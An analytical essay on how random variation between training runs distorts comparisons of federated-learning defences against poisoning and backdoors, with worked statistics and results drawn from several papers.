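In Flower, a widely used simulation framework, the standard deviation of final accuracy was 1.24 pp with uncontrolled seeds. Setting a global seed for all the usual random-number generators reduced it to 0.18 pp. It was zero in BlazeFL, which uses a separate generator for each client and always adds the updates in the same order. BlazeFL's global models were bit-for-bit identical across runs after every round, whether one client trained at a time or 64 did. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation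 (the 95 per cent interval extends from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate), but the difference between 1.24 and 0.18 pp is much larger than this uncertainty.

To find the cause of the remaining 0.18 pp, Azuma and Nishio followed the raw scores one client's model gave one image in ten runs with the same global seed. The scores were identical at the start of the first round. After the server averaged the updates once, the scores differed by about one part in a million. From the third round on, the runs visibly moved apart. This fits the explanation that Flower added the updates in the order the clients finished, which changed the rounding, and that training then amplified the differences.

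After five rounds, BlazeFL's accuracy was only 20.53 per cent on a task where guessing gives 10, so neither 1.24 nor 0.18 is a good estimate for a finished model. With more training, the 1.24 could shrink and the 0.18 could grow, because the spread between seeds ordinarily shrinks a great deal as a model converges, while rounding differences had only five rounds to grow. A global seed therefore probably helps less in a full-length experiment than the drop from 1.24 to 0.18 suggests.

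A standard deviation of zero means only that the program can repeat one result exactly. A different seed would give a different result, and BlazeFL does not reduce the variation between seeds. Azuma and Nishio claim exact repetition only on the same machine with the same software. They also warn that some standard functions for cropping and flipping images draw from the global random number generator, which would make repeated runs differ again.

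### One source of chance is nearly as bad as all of them

Morin and Willetts made the same comparison over full runs of ordinary training. They trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, 50 times with the same seeds and 50 times with different ones. The standard deviation of accuracy with the same seeds was 74 per cent of that with different seeds. They concluded that the GPU's rounding is the main source of the variation, ahead of the initial weights and the batch order.

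The measurement is a good reason to distrust a fixed seed, but the conclusion about dominance does not follow from it. Summers and Dinneen let one source of variation change at a time, fixed all the others, and did 100 runs for each row of this table. cuDNN is the library that runs the network's calculations on the GPU.

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (pp) |
|---|---|
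| Initial weights | 0.23 |
| Batch order | 0.25 |
| Random changes to the images | 0.23 |
| Rounding in cuDNN | 0.22 |
| All four | 0.26 |
| One binary digit of one initial weight | 0.21 |

With all four sources varying, the standard deviation was 0.26 pp, little more than with any one of them alone. If the sources made separate contributions, their variances would add up and the standard deviation would be √(0.23² + 0.25² + 0.23² + 0.22²), or about 0.47 pp. The reasoning of Morin and Willetts would also attribute 88 per cent of the variation to the initial weights and 96 per cent to the batch order, which cannot both be true. The better explanation is that training drives two runs about equally far apart whichever source first made them differ. Controlling three of the four sources therefore reduces the variation very little.

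Fixing only the beginning of training does not reduce the variation much either. Summers and Dinneen trained models identically for the first 50 epochs and then let one source of randomness vary. The final spread was nearly as large as when that source varied from the start.

The spread depends on the network and the task. With all sources varying, it was 0.43 pp for a 6-layer network on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 pp for an 18-layer one. On MNIST, where accuracy was above 99 per cent, it was 0.05 pp.

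### Luck on the test set

A reported accuracy also depends on the choice of test images, which causes sampling error even when the model is fixed. If the model is right 80 per cent of the time, the standard error of its score on 10,000 images is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000), or 0.4 pp.

Run-to-run standard deviation measures how much the scores of different models vary on the same 10,000 test images. Repeating the training a hundred times gives a precise average for those images but does not reduce the sampling error of the test set. A larger test set reduces that error, but real differences in accuracy between the models remain.

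In ordinary training, a run that scores higher than other runs of the same experiment produces a model that is practically no better on other images, according to *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023). Jordan trained a small network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times with different seeds. After 64 epochs, the standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.15 pp, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 pp apart. Jordan then split the test set into halves and picked the quarter of the runs that did best on the first half. On the second half, these runs beat the average by only 0.02 pp.

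The explanation is that the runs make their errors almost independently from image to image. If εᵢ is the share of runs that misclassify image i, and errors on different images are independent, the variance of accuracy over n test images is

Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) / n²

Suppose that every run gets 7,000 of the 10,000 images right and 1,000 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 2,000. All the models are equally good, with an expected accuracy of 80 per cent, but their scores vary because some runs get more of the uncertain images right by chance. The standard deviation is √(2,000 × 0.25)/10,000, or about 0.22 pp. For Jordan's network, the formula predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 pp, and the observed value was 0.149 pp. Jordan estimated from this small excess that the models' true accuracy, on an unlimited supply of similar images, varied by only 0.033 pp.

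Jordan also found cases in which runs did differ in true accuracy. After only four epochs, the standard deviation was 0.56 pp for the scores and 0.52 pp for true accuracy. Networks trained on ordinary photographs (the ImageNet collection) varied in true accuracy by 0.03 pp on similar photographs but by 0.26 pp on sketches of the same kinds of object. Unstable training had the largest effect. The language model BERT varied by about 2.1 pp when Jordan trained it further on a small task. The breast-cancer runs that collapsed at FLamby's default learning rate are a federated example of the same instability.

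For a given average accuracy, the formula gives the largest standard deviation when every image is equally hard, and this maximum equals the sampling error of the test set. For a model that is right 80 per cent of the time on 10,000 images, independent errors cannot produce a run-to-run standard deviation above 0.4 pp. If the observed standard deviation is well above that, some of the models are better than others.

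### When the partition changes

Jordan's runs all trained on the same pooled images, so they don't show how accuracy varies when a new seed also changes how the images are divided among clients. *FedGPS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports such results for plain federated averaging with no attacker, a baseline for its method of training on skewed data. The experiment divided CIFAR-10 among ten clients with a Dirichlet distribution (α = 0.1, a strong skew) and picked five clients per round. It used five partitions and trained on each with three seeds, which changed the initial weights and the choice of clients. The table gives the mean and standard deviation, over the three seeds, of the best accuracy each run reached during training, in per cent.

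| Partition | One local pass per round | Five local passes per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.29 ± 0.67 | 85.99 ± 0.37 |
| 2 | 82.29 ± 2.79 | 84.76 ± 1.48 |
| 3 | 80.11 ± 0.56 | 82.90 ± 1.16 |
| 4 | 68.67 ± 0.19 | 71.69 ± 2.22 |
| 5 | 69.09 ± 3.36 | 67.20 ± 2.19 |

The spread between seeds can be separated from the spread between partitions using these results. With one local pass, the five seed variances average 3.97, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.0 pp between seeds on the same partition. The variance of the five partition means is 55.7. About 1.3 of this comes from the seeds, because each mean is taken over only three runs and so includes a third of the seed variance. Subtracting it leaves 54.4, a standard deviation of about 7.4 pp between partitions. The same calculation for five local passes gives 1.6 pp between seeds and 8.4 pp between partitions.

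The partition thus affected accuracy several times as much as everything the training seed controlled. The exact ratio is uncertain because there were only five partitions. If partition means are roughly normally distributed, the 95 per cent interval for their standard deviation is about 4 to 21 pp. The second column does not narrow this interval because it uses the same five partitions, with a different training schedule.

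The standard deviations in single rows are even less certain. With three runs, the 95 per cent interval extends from about half the estimate to six times the estimate. Partition 4, for example, has the smallest standard deviation of the five partitions with one local pass (0.19 pp), but the largest with five passes. The one-pass figure alone could suggest that this partition gives very repeatable results.

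Jordan's result does not carry over to changed partitions. At 69 per cent accuracy, the sampling error of a 10,000-image test set is about 0.46 pp, while partitions 1 and 4 are 15.6 pp apart. No plausible change of test images would reverse their order, so partition 1 leads to better models than partition 4. Jordan's result does not fully carry over to changed training seeds either. A spread of 2.0 pp on one partition is far above the limit for independent errors, so some seeds must have produced better models than others. On partition 5, for example, the three seeds with one local pass ended at 65.9, 68.9 and 72.6 per cent. With one local pass, the spreads on partitions 1, 3 and 4 are small enough that test-set sampling error could explain much of them.

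Accuracy varies less between partitions on some datasets. Yang and colleagues also drew five partitions of SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and trained on each with one seed. Accuracy was between 92.1 and 92.7 per cent on four partitions and 85.6 per cent on the fifth. On CIFAR-100, accuracy ranged only from 66.5 to 70.6 per cent. One likely reason is that an uneven split of any one class matters less when there are 100 classes. They also report that the gap between partitions widened on CIFAR-10 when they lowered α to 0.05, though they tried only two partitions at that setting.

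The phrase "averaged over five seeds" can therefore describe very different experiments. If the seed also determines the partition, the standard deviation includes variation from both the partition and training. Yang and colleagues report a standard deviation of 7.11 pp for all 15 runs with one local pass. If the partition stays fixed, the standard deviation includes only variation from training and is about 2 pp. The smaller figure is the relevant one for a particular group of hospitals, whose data are already divided among them, while the larger is required for claims about federations in general.

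An older paper, *Robust Training of Federated Models with Extremely Label Deficiency* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), reports a similar spread between seeds in federations where only some clients have labelled data. Its simplest baseline ran federated averaging on the labelled data alone, which four of the ten clients held, with three seeds and the same Dirichlet skew. The standard deviation of accuracy was 1.50 pp on CIFAR-10, 0.52 on CIFAR-100, 3.79 on Fashion-MNIST and 5.06 on SVHN. In the paper's main results, which come from a single seed, the baseline reached 51.1 per cent on SVHN, 5.3 pp below the three-seed average of 56.4. The spread would probably be smaller if every client had labels, because the federation would have more labelled data. If the seeds also changed which four clients had labels, part of the spread comes from the data and not from training.

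### Skewed clients, small draws and swings between rounds

Accuracy varies much more between runs of a skewed federation than between runs of ordinary training on the same images, because the mixture of classes in each round depends on which clients the server draws. In ordinary training, every batch is a random sample of all the classes, so two runs see nearly the same mixture throughout.

Suppose that ten clients divide the images of ten equally common classes, and that one client holds all the horses. If the server draws five clients at random per round, horses are missing from half the rounds. In another partition, three clients might share the horses, and the server then draws none of the three in only 21 of the 252 possible selections, or 8 per cent of rounds. Both partitions have the same α and the same total number of horse images, but the second is easier to train on. Partitions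 drawn from one distribution can therefore lead to very different accuracies.

Drawing fewer clients makes the problem worse. If the server picks only two clients per round, horse images are missing from 80 per cent of rounds instead of 50 per cent in the first partition, and from 47 per cent instead of 8 per cent in the second.

When none of the clients selected for a round has images of horses, every training image in that round pushes the model towards an answer other than "horse". The averaged model can lose much of its ability to recognise horses in that single round. Horses make up a tenth of the test images, so this alone can lower overall accuracy by up to 10 pp, and accuracy can then recover when the client with the horses next takes part. More local steps can make these swings larger, but they don't occur when the data is split evenly across clients.

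Drawing fewer clients per round also lowers the accuracy around which a run fluctuates. Yang and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients, trained for 500 rounds, and compared different numbers of clients per round. Federated averaging reached 34.6 per cent with five clients per round, 48.2 with ten, 67.4 with twenty and 72.5 with fifty. These are the best accuracies of each run, so an unlucky last round cannot explain the low ones. At 35 or 48 per cent the model is probably still far from converged, and Jordan found real differences between seeds at that stage even in ordinary training.

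When a study reports accuracy at the last round, the round-to-round swings add to the spread between runs. Suppose that a run's average accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.5 pp between seeds, and that accuracy swings around that average with a standard deviation of 1.5 pp from round to round. The last-round accuracies of repeated runs then have a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 1.5²), or about 1.6 pp, most of which comes from the round at which training happened to stop. Averaging the last ten evaluations would reduce this to about 0.7 pp if they were independent, though in practice the reduction is smaller. Reporting the best round also removes most of the effect of the swings. Yang and colleagues' best-round accuracies varied by 2.0 pp between seeds, so their last-round accuracies probably varied by more.

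## How does this variation mislead comparisons of defences?

Two training runs can differ by a percentage point or more even when the defence has no effect on accuracy. Run-to-run variation can therefore make a defence appear to reduce accuracy when it does not, hide a real reduction, or make a defence appear to improve accuracy. Common habits make this worse, such as comparing every defence with one baseline run or reporting only the best seed. The risk is greatest when differences are small, as they are in most claims about no-attack accuracy.

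### The spread of a difference

Suppose an experimenter runs the undefended configuration n times and the defended one n times, all with independent seeds, and both have the same run-to-run standard deviation σ. Each average then has variance σ²/n. The measured cost is one average minus the other. Variances of independent quantities add even under subtraction, because an error in either average shifts the result. The measured cost therefore has variance

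σ²/n + σ²/n = 2σ²/n

and its standard deviation is √(2σ²/n). With σ = 1 pp and one run on each side, that is 1.41 pp. If the variation is bell-shaped and the defence does nothing, the two runs will differ by 0.8 pp or more about 57 per cent of the time. The invented defence from the start had a measured cost of exactly 0.8 pp. Two runs of one and the same program would show a gap at least that large more often than not.

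More runs narrow the range, but slowly. The experimenter must also estimate σ from the same few runs, which widens the confidence interval. With an estimated σ of 1 pp and three runs per side, the 95 per cent interval for the accuracy lost to the defence is 2.78 × √(2/3), or about 2.3 pp, either way. With five runs per side, it is 2.31 × √(2/5), or about 1.5 pp. The table repeats the calculation for a σ of 0.2 pp, typical of ordinary training on all of CIFAR-10, and for 2 pp, roughly the spread between seeds in the skewed ten-client federation of Yang and colleagues.

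| σ (pp) | Chance that two single runs of one configuration differ by 0.8 pp or more | 95% half-width, three runs per side (pp) | 95% half-width, five runs per side (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 57% | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 78% | 4.5 | 2.9 |

The five invented undefended runs had a standard deviation of 0.63 pp. If five defended runs had the same spread and averaged 79.2 per cent, the interval for the loss in benign accuracy would run from −0.1 to 1.7 pp. At the lower end, the defence does not reduce accuracy. At the upper end, it is worth deploying only if attackers target at least about 7 per cent of trainings. Ten full training runs would therefore not be enough to decide whether to deploy it.

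### Costs that appear, vanish or turn into gains

Half of the gaps that arise by chance make the defence look worse. With σ = 1 pp and one run per side, a harmless defence will look at least 0.8 pp worse than plain averaging about 29 per cent of the time. Someone promoting a rival method could report that gap in good faith as a known weakness.

The opposite error is just as likely. If the defence really costs 0.8 pp, the defended run will still match or beat the undefended one 29 per cent of the time. Averages of three runs reduce this to 16 per cent and averages of five to 10 per cent. A significance test gives little protection here. With five runs per side, a standard t-test at the 5 per cent level would detect a true cost of 0.8 pp only about one time in five, so "no significant difference" is the expected result for a defence that does lose accuracy. (Tests designed to establish equality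 work differently.)

Some papers report that their defence improves accuracy when nobody attacks. This can happen, for example if clipping keeps some runs from collapsing. But a defence with no effect on benign accuracy will also show a gain of 0.8 pp or more in 29 per cent of single-run comparisons at σ = 1 pp. If twenty groups each tried such a defence once, about six would see that gain, and their results would be the most attractive to publish.

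### One baseline for every defence

A typical results table has one row for federated averaging and several for defences, and readers compare every defence with that one row. If chance raises the averaging run's accuracy by 1 pp, every defence appears to reduce accuracy by 1 pp more than it does. If eight defences have no effect and each is compared with a separate baseline run, the chance that all eight look worse than averaging is 1 in 256. With a shared baseline, the chance rises to 1 in 9, because each of the nine runs is equally likely to be the best. The shared error cancels when two defences are compared with each other.

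The no-attack results for FoundationFL, a defence that Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, show how much such a table can and can't support. In each round, the server finds the largest and smallest value of every parameter among the clients' updates. It picks the client whose update is farthest from these extremes, adds many copies of that update to the pool, and then takes the trimmed mean or the median. The copies make the pool more uniform, so outliers have less influence. These are some of the shares of test examples misclassified without an attack:

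| Dataset | FedAvg | Trimmed mean | Median | FoundationFL with trimmed mean | FoundationFL with median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Phone-sensor activity | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Purchase | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Celebrity faces (smiling or not) | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
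| CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Fang and colleagues conclude that FoundationFL "mirrors the performance of FedAvg" when there is no attack. With the trimmed mean, its reported error equals FedAvg's on all six datasets, but the errors are rounded to two decimals, so a true loss in accuracy of 0.8 pp could go unseen on any of them. The paper doesn't report the number of repeats, the seeds or error bars, so readers can't tell how much uncertainty run-to-run variation adds to the rounding.

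The table still provides evidence that some defences lose accuracy. Fang and colleagues compared eight defences with FedAvg on six datasets, which makes 48 comparisons. The defence had a higher error than FedAvg in 29, the same reported error in 19 and a lower error in none. A lucky FedAvg run could explain this on one dataset, but FedAvg would have to be lucky on all six to explain the whole pattern. Together with gaps of up to 8 points, this is strong evidence that the plain trimmed mean and median lose accuracy in these set-ups, and that FoundationFL loses less. The table gives errors to only two decimal places, which is too coarse to show whether FoundationFL loses any accuracy at all.

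### A baseline from somewhere else

Copying the undefended accuracy from another paper saves computing time but reintroduces the problem of mismatched configurations. If the published baseline is 1 pp too low for the new set-up, a defence that lowers accuracy by 0.8 pp will seem to raise it by 0.2 pp, no matter how many defended runs the experimenter makes. Dao and colleagues describe the inconsistencies between the settings of backdoor studies as "severe", so a copied baseline is unlikely to match the new set-up by chance.

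Rebuilding the defence instead of the baseline can also distort a comparison. In *When Does Trust Help?*, Tusar and Sazid (2026) compared defences against backdoors in federated intrusion detection, where clients jointly train a model to recognise hostile network traffic. One of the defences was P4P, whose inventors had reported accuracy gains. Their code was not public, so Tusar and Sazid rebuilt it from the published description. With poisoning clients present, their version had a macro-F1 of 0.275 on one dataset, against 0.296 for plain averaging. Macro-F1 combines missed detections and false alarms for each class, then averages over the classes. Tusar and Sazid blame missing hyperparameters and a filter that, as they had configured it, excluded honest clients with unusual data. They sensibly do not claim that their own method beats P4P.

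### Choosing the best run

The best of several runs tends to overestimate a configuration's mean accuracy. If accuracy is normally distributed across runs, the best of five is on average 1.16σ above the mean. If σ is 1 pp and a paper compares the best of five defended runs with the average undefended run, a defence that lowers accuracy by 0.8 pp will appear, on average, to raise it by about 0.4 pp. Reporting the best training round for only one of the two configurations has a similar effect.

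Comparing the best run of each method is fairer but still favours the more erratic one. In Tusar and Sazid's results over six seeds, again with poisoning clients present, their defence RepGuard had a mean macro-F1 of 0.683 with a standard deviation of 0.012, while FLTrust had a mean of 0.626 with a standard deviation of 0.056. As a rough estimate, the best of six runs lies about 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, which gives 0.698 for RepGuard and 0.697 for FLTrust. A paper that reported only the best seeds would have found a tie, although RepGuard is nearly 6 points better on average and varies far less between seeds.

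Tuning also selects for the best run. If an experimenter tries 16 equally good settings of a defence, with one run each, the best score will be on average about 1.77σ above their common mean. If the paper then compares that score with a single baseline run at a default setting, the defence gains an advantage of about 1.8 pp when σ = 1 pp. Reporting a fresh run at the chosen setting instead would remove this advantage.

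When the settings do differ in quality, noise also leads the experimenter to pick the wrong one, and a fresh run doesn't correct that. Kuo, Thaker and colleagues measured this effect in *On Noisy Evaluation in Federated Hyperparameter Tuning* (2022). They trained models with 128 random settings of learning rates, batch size and related choices, then repeatedly drew 16 of these, scored them on a sample of the validation clients, picked the winner and checked its error on all the validation clients. Scoring on small samples raised the winner's median error by up to 8 per cent on CIFAR-10 and up to 2 per cent on three other datasets. The unluckier quarter of searches did even worse. Scoring on about 100 clients was enough to avoid most of the increase in error.

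The noise in those experiments came from the choice of validation clients, not from training seeds, but ranking settings by single noisy runs causes the same problem. Kuo and colleagues found that, with enough noise, more elaborate search methods did worse than simple random search. Noise can mislead a comparison of defences when tuning is unequal. If researchers choose the defence's settings carefully and the baseline's from a few noisy scores, part of the baseline's loss from poor tuning will look like a strength of the defence.

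### Scores built on the baseline

An error in the no-attack accuracy also causes errors in measures of attacks. Attack impact is the no-attack accuracy minus the accuracy under attack, so a no-attack accuracy that is 1 pp too high makes the impact 1 pp too high. If a measure divides the two accuracies instead, the size of the error depends on the accuracy level.

Zhang and colleagues use a ratio in FLPoison to score defences against targeted attacks:

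accuracy under attack / accuracy without attack + 1 − attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of manipulated test inputs that the model classifies as the attacker wants. A perfect defence scores 2, and the best in the benchmark reach about 1.75. Zhang and colleagues score attacks by adding the attack success rate to the same ratio, so a high score means a backdoor that works without damaging ordinary accuracy.

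Suppose a model has 63 per cent accuracy under attack. The ratio of this accuracy to the baseline is 0.913 if the baseline is measured at 69 per cent, 0.900 at 70 and 0.887 at 71. A 2 pp change in the baseline changes the score as much as a 2.6 pp change in the attack success rate. At a baseline of 35 per cent, an error of 1 pp would shift the same ratio twice as far. If both accuracies come from single runs with σ = 1 pp, the ratio has a standard deviation of about 0.019, and the difference in ratio between two equally good defences has a standard deviation of about 0.027. Gaps of less than about 0.05 between such scores are therefore weak evidence of which defence is better.

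In one of the benchmark's own results, average accuracy over the defences was higher under attack than without one. On MNIST with a skewed split and several local iterations per round, it was 91.4 per cent without an attack and 92.7 per cent under BadNets, which plants a backdoor by stamping a mark on training images. The ratio of the second figure to the first is 1.014. Chance could explain this, and so could one defence that failed in the no-attack run.

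That anomaly barely affects the ranking of attacks. BadNets scores 1.92 there, and the runner-up, which hides its backdoor in unusual images, scores 1.68. Both scores use the same denominator, so an error in the baseline changes them by the same proportion. Comparisons of defences are less reliable if each defence has its own denominator, because the errors are then independent. The ratio can also favour a defence with poor benign accuracy. A rule that falls from 80 to 72 per cent scores 0.90, while one that falls from 72 to 70 per cent scores 0.97. The second rule scores higher although it is less accurate both with and without the attack.

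### A gap that six seeds did not confirm

Tusar and Sazid report a finding that weakened when they added runs. Their pilot, with three seeds, suggested that RepGuard+, a variant of their defence, suppressed backdoors significantly better than FLTrust on NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, one of their three datasets. With six seeds, the attack success rates were 0.400 for RepGuard+ and 0.586 for FLTrust, and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.20). This finding concerns attack success, but small samples create the same problem for comparisons of benign accuracy.

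If accuracy is normally distributed across runs, the standard deviation calculated from three runs is less than half its true value 22 per cent of the time. The t-test allows for this on average, but a study that makes many comparisons will include some where the spread happens to look small and the gap between defences large, and those are the comparisons that reach significance.

Tusar and Sazid correctly report the difference between RepGuard+ and FLTrust over six seeds as not significant, and claim no advantage. This does not show that the two defences are equal. If the p-value comes from the paired t-test they used for their other comparisons, the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 0.51 in favour of RepGuard+ to 0.14 in favour of FLTrust.

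Another of their figures moved in the same direction, but the comparison it supported still held. On a different dataset with very skewed clients, RepGuard's attack success rate rose from 0.36 with three seeds to 0.48 with six. If the pilot runs are among the six, the three new seeds averaged 0.60. Chance could easily produce a shift of this size, because the standard deviation between seeds was 0.31, which gives the average of three runs a standard error of about 0.18. FLTrust's rate of 0.86 was still well above 0.48. However, the strength of the evidence depends somewhat on the test used. The paired t-test gave p = 0.008, while the Wilcoxon test, which uses only the ranks of the differences, gave p = 0.06.

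### Many cells with one run each

Running a large benchmark means choosing between testing more combinations and repeating each one. FLPoison covers 2,040 combinations, with no stated number of repeats. If each combination in such a benchmark is run just once, only some of its rankings can be trusted.

Averages over attacks are more reliable than results for single attacks. FLPoison has eight untargeted attacks, and averaging over eight independent runs cuts the noise by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. With FedSGD on a skewed split of MNIST, FLTrust had a mean accuracy of 88.3 per cent under these attacks, compared with 47.0 for plain averaging, a gap too large for any plausible training noise to explain. On an even split, FLTrust reached 95.4 and another defence, DnC, reached 95.1. Eight runs give far too little precision to rank these two.

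Averaging across attacks works only if the runs are independent. If the whole matrix uses one seed, all the cells may share the same partition and initial weights. Accuracy can depend heavily on the partition, and a partition might suit one defence better than another. In that case, the matrix ranks the defences on that one partition, however many attacks it contains.

Each defence has only one no-attack score per configuration, with no set of eight attacks to average over. If the defences are similar, a ranking by that score is nearly all noise. Ten defences with σ = 1 pp would show an average gap of about 3.1 pp between the highest and lowest scores, so a reader would see a ranking even though all ten are equally good. Agreement across several datasets would be better evidence of a real difference than the size of the gap in any one of them.

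### One score at the end of training

Even with many seeds, a score from the last round can mislead. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* that an attack's success in the final round is not enough to judge it. They used their software, TFLlib, to re-implement published attacks under more realistic conditions, and many became unstable or visibly reduced benign accuracy. They want studies to measure how well an attack works, how steady it is over time and how much it reduces benign accuracy.

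Random client selection is one reason for the instability, because the number of attackers varies from round to round, whereas many attack papers assume it is fixed. Chen and colleagues calculate that if a server draws 10 of 100 clients, an attacker would have to control 71 of them to be 99 per cent sure of having at least four in a given round. With 10 attackers among the 100, a third of the rounds would contain none, and fewer than 1 per cent would contain four or more. The success rate in the last round therefore depends partly on how many attackers the server drew shortly before, so a difference between two defences in that round can be partly due to chance.

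A low final attack success rate can also come from a bad model. On one of Tusar and Sazid's datasets, the backdoor succeeded about 33 per cent of the time against plain averaging and nearly always against the defences. Anyone who looked at attack success without the accuracy figures would conclude that the defences did harm. Tusar and Sazid attribute the difference to plain averaging's weaker classifier, which had not learned the task well enough to learn the backdoor either.

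The same caution applies to runs without an attack in a federation whose clients hold skewed data. Which model is more accurate, the defended or the undefended one, may change if training stops one round later.

### Which findings survive the noise

Run-to-run variation matters little for many results on defences under attack, because the attack's effect is much larger. In *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026), three of ten clients sent random noise while the others trained on CIFAR-10. Plain averaging ended at 9.4 per cent accuracy, no better than guessing, while the defence FedTether ended at 72 per cent. With σ = 2 pp, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.8 pp, and the gap here is more than twenty times that. One run of each method is therefore enough to show that plain averaging fails under this attack and that FedTether does not.

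The same paper reports that FedTether matches plain averaging when nobody attacks. The large gap does not support that claim, which would need runs precise enough to rule out an accuracy loss of about one point.

*LiBRA* (2026) shows a similar contrast between large and small effects. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor triggered by one changed pixel succeeded 98.35 ± 0.19 per cent of the time under plain averaging, 10.57 ± 0.63 per cent under Krum and 9.92 ± 0.56 per cent under a variant called Krum-Lite. Krum clearly blocks the backdoor, but the difference between the two Krum versions is about the size of the noise. The same table lists "clean accuracy" as 82.0 per cent for plain averaging and 71.4 per cent for Krum. These figures come from models trained under attack and tested on unaltered images, so the difference between them does not measure how much accuracy Krum loses when there are no attackers.

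Noise can also be large when effects are large. The attack success rate against Bulyan, a defence that combines Krum with a step resembling the trimmed mean, was 52.79 ± 4.89 per cent in the same experiment, and in three cells of *LiBRA* the repeats spanned more than 5 points. An attack that only sometimes succeeds produces more variation than benign training does, so a single run could make the defence look effective or broken.

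*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) tests defences on predicting how long an engine will last. It reports the root-mean-square prediction error (lower is better) with standard deviations over five seeds. When attackers coordinated, the error was 31.6 ± 1.1 under Krum and 87.1 under both the trimmed mean and the median, a difference large enough to be clear without a statistical test. Without an attack, the four aggregation methods had errors of 20.33 ± 1.72, 20.95 ± 1.21, 20.95 ± 1.21 and 23.59 ± 1.10. The gap between the lowest and the highest is about 3.6 times its standard error, so five seeds were enough to detect it. The gap of 0.62 between the lowest and the next lowest is only two thirds of its standard error, so five seeds were too few to distinguish a real difference from chance.

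## What do defences cost when nobody attacks, and which no-attack run is the right baseline?

With only honest clients, a defence reduces measured accuracy by anywhere from an undetectable amount to more than 26 percentage points. The loss depends mainly on how much honest data the aggregation rule ignores, but also on the baseline. In one federation of four hospitals, median aggregation is more accurate than one version of ordinary averaging and less accurate than another.

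### How a defence loses honest data

A rule that limits the influence of outlying updates also limits honest clients whose data are unusual.

Suppose six honest hospitals train a model to classify skin lesions, and one of its parameters helps it recognise a rare type. Four hospitals have no cases of this type and propose no change to the parameter. The fifth has a few cases and proposes a change of 3, and the sixth, a specialist clinic, proposes 9.

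| Rule | Calculation | Change to the parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 3 + 9)/6 | 2 |
| Clipping every value to at most 4 | (0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 3 + 4)/6 | 1.17 |
| Trimmed mean, one assumed attacker | (0 + 0 + 0 + 3)/4 | 0.75 |
| Trimmed mean, two assumed attackers | (0 + 0)/2 | 0 |
| Median | middle two values, 0 and 0 | 0 |

Under the median, the parameter doesn't change while four hospitals send no change to it, so longer training doesn't help. Clipping keeps every client in the average and shortens only the long updates. It mainly slows training, which extra rounds can at least partly offset. Krum would use the whole update from one of the four hospitals without cases and discard the other five hospitals' updates to every parameter.

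Krum can lose accuracy even when all clients have similar data, because it uses only one client's update. Averaging ten equally noisy updates reduces the random error to about a third (1/√10) of that of a single update, and Krum loses most of this reduction.

For the other rules, the loss depends heavily on skew. If all six hospitals saw similar patients, they might propose 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, and every rule in the table would return 2. The median of any set of numbers lies within one standard deviation of their mean, so the median can be far from the mean only when the proposals differ widely. Malkani cites earlier work by Karimireddy and colleagues showing that coordinate-wise medians bias a model towards groups of clients that resemble each other.

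The number of attackers the server assumes determines how much it discards, even when there are none. With six clients, the trimmed mean averages four values per parameter if the server assumes one attacker, but only two if it assumes two attackers.

Han and colleagues gave similar explanations in 2023, when they ran three defences in their FedSecurity benchmark with only honest clients. Ten clients trained a network on a skewed split of CIFAR-10. Multi-Krum averaged five of the ten updates in each round and discarded the other five. FoolsGold reweighted the clients. The third defence used the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, and it was the only one they described as causing a significant loss of accuracy.

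They concluded that a practical defence should switch on only after detecting an attack, and then developed one. This experiment is an early example of the right comparison, but they report it as accuracy curves and don't state how many times they repeated the runs, so it shows the direction of the effect better than its size.

### Three hospital federations with the defence switched on

Malkani measured the cost much more precisely, using three medical datasets that keep their natural division among institutions. The heart-disease dataset covers four hospitals with 486 training patients in total, the breast-cancer dataset six regions with 866 patients, and the skin-lesion dataset six centres with 18,597 images. All the models are linear. For skin lesions, a pre-trained network turns each image into a list of features, and the clients train only a linear classifier on those features.

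Malkani also fixed in advance how to choose the learning rate and the clipping threshold, but later had to amend two of the learning-rate rules, and recorded the dates of the changes. On the skin-lesion dataset, for example, the original rule gave a rate at which accuracy did not level off, so Malkani switched to the rate that FLamby had published for ordinary averaging. Some of the accuracy lost on that dataset may therefore be due to running the defences at a rate chosen for averaging.

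In every defended run, the server assumed one attacker, although there was none. The table gives the average score over 20 seeds: accuracy for heart disease, the C-index times 100 for breast cancer, and balanced accuracy for skin lesions. "Equal" and "by size" refer to how the clients are weighted.

| Rule | Heart, equal | Heart, by size | Breast, equal | Breast, by size | Skin, equal | Skin, by size |
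|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 70.9 | 74.3 | 82.0 | 82.6 | 49.6 | 54.8 |
| Centred clipping | 73.4 | 74.7 | 81.9 | 82.5 | 49.4 | 54.6 |
| Multi-Krum | – | – | 81.2 | 81.8 | 48.0 | 52.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.8 | 74.3 | 80.5 | 80.7 | 46.5 | 48.8 |
| Median | 72.8 | 73.8 | 79.2 | 80.5 | 44.3 | 48.9 |
| Geometric median | 70.1 | 74.5 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 44.2 | 49.0 |
| Krum | – | – | 69.0 | – | 23.2 | – |

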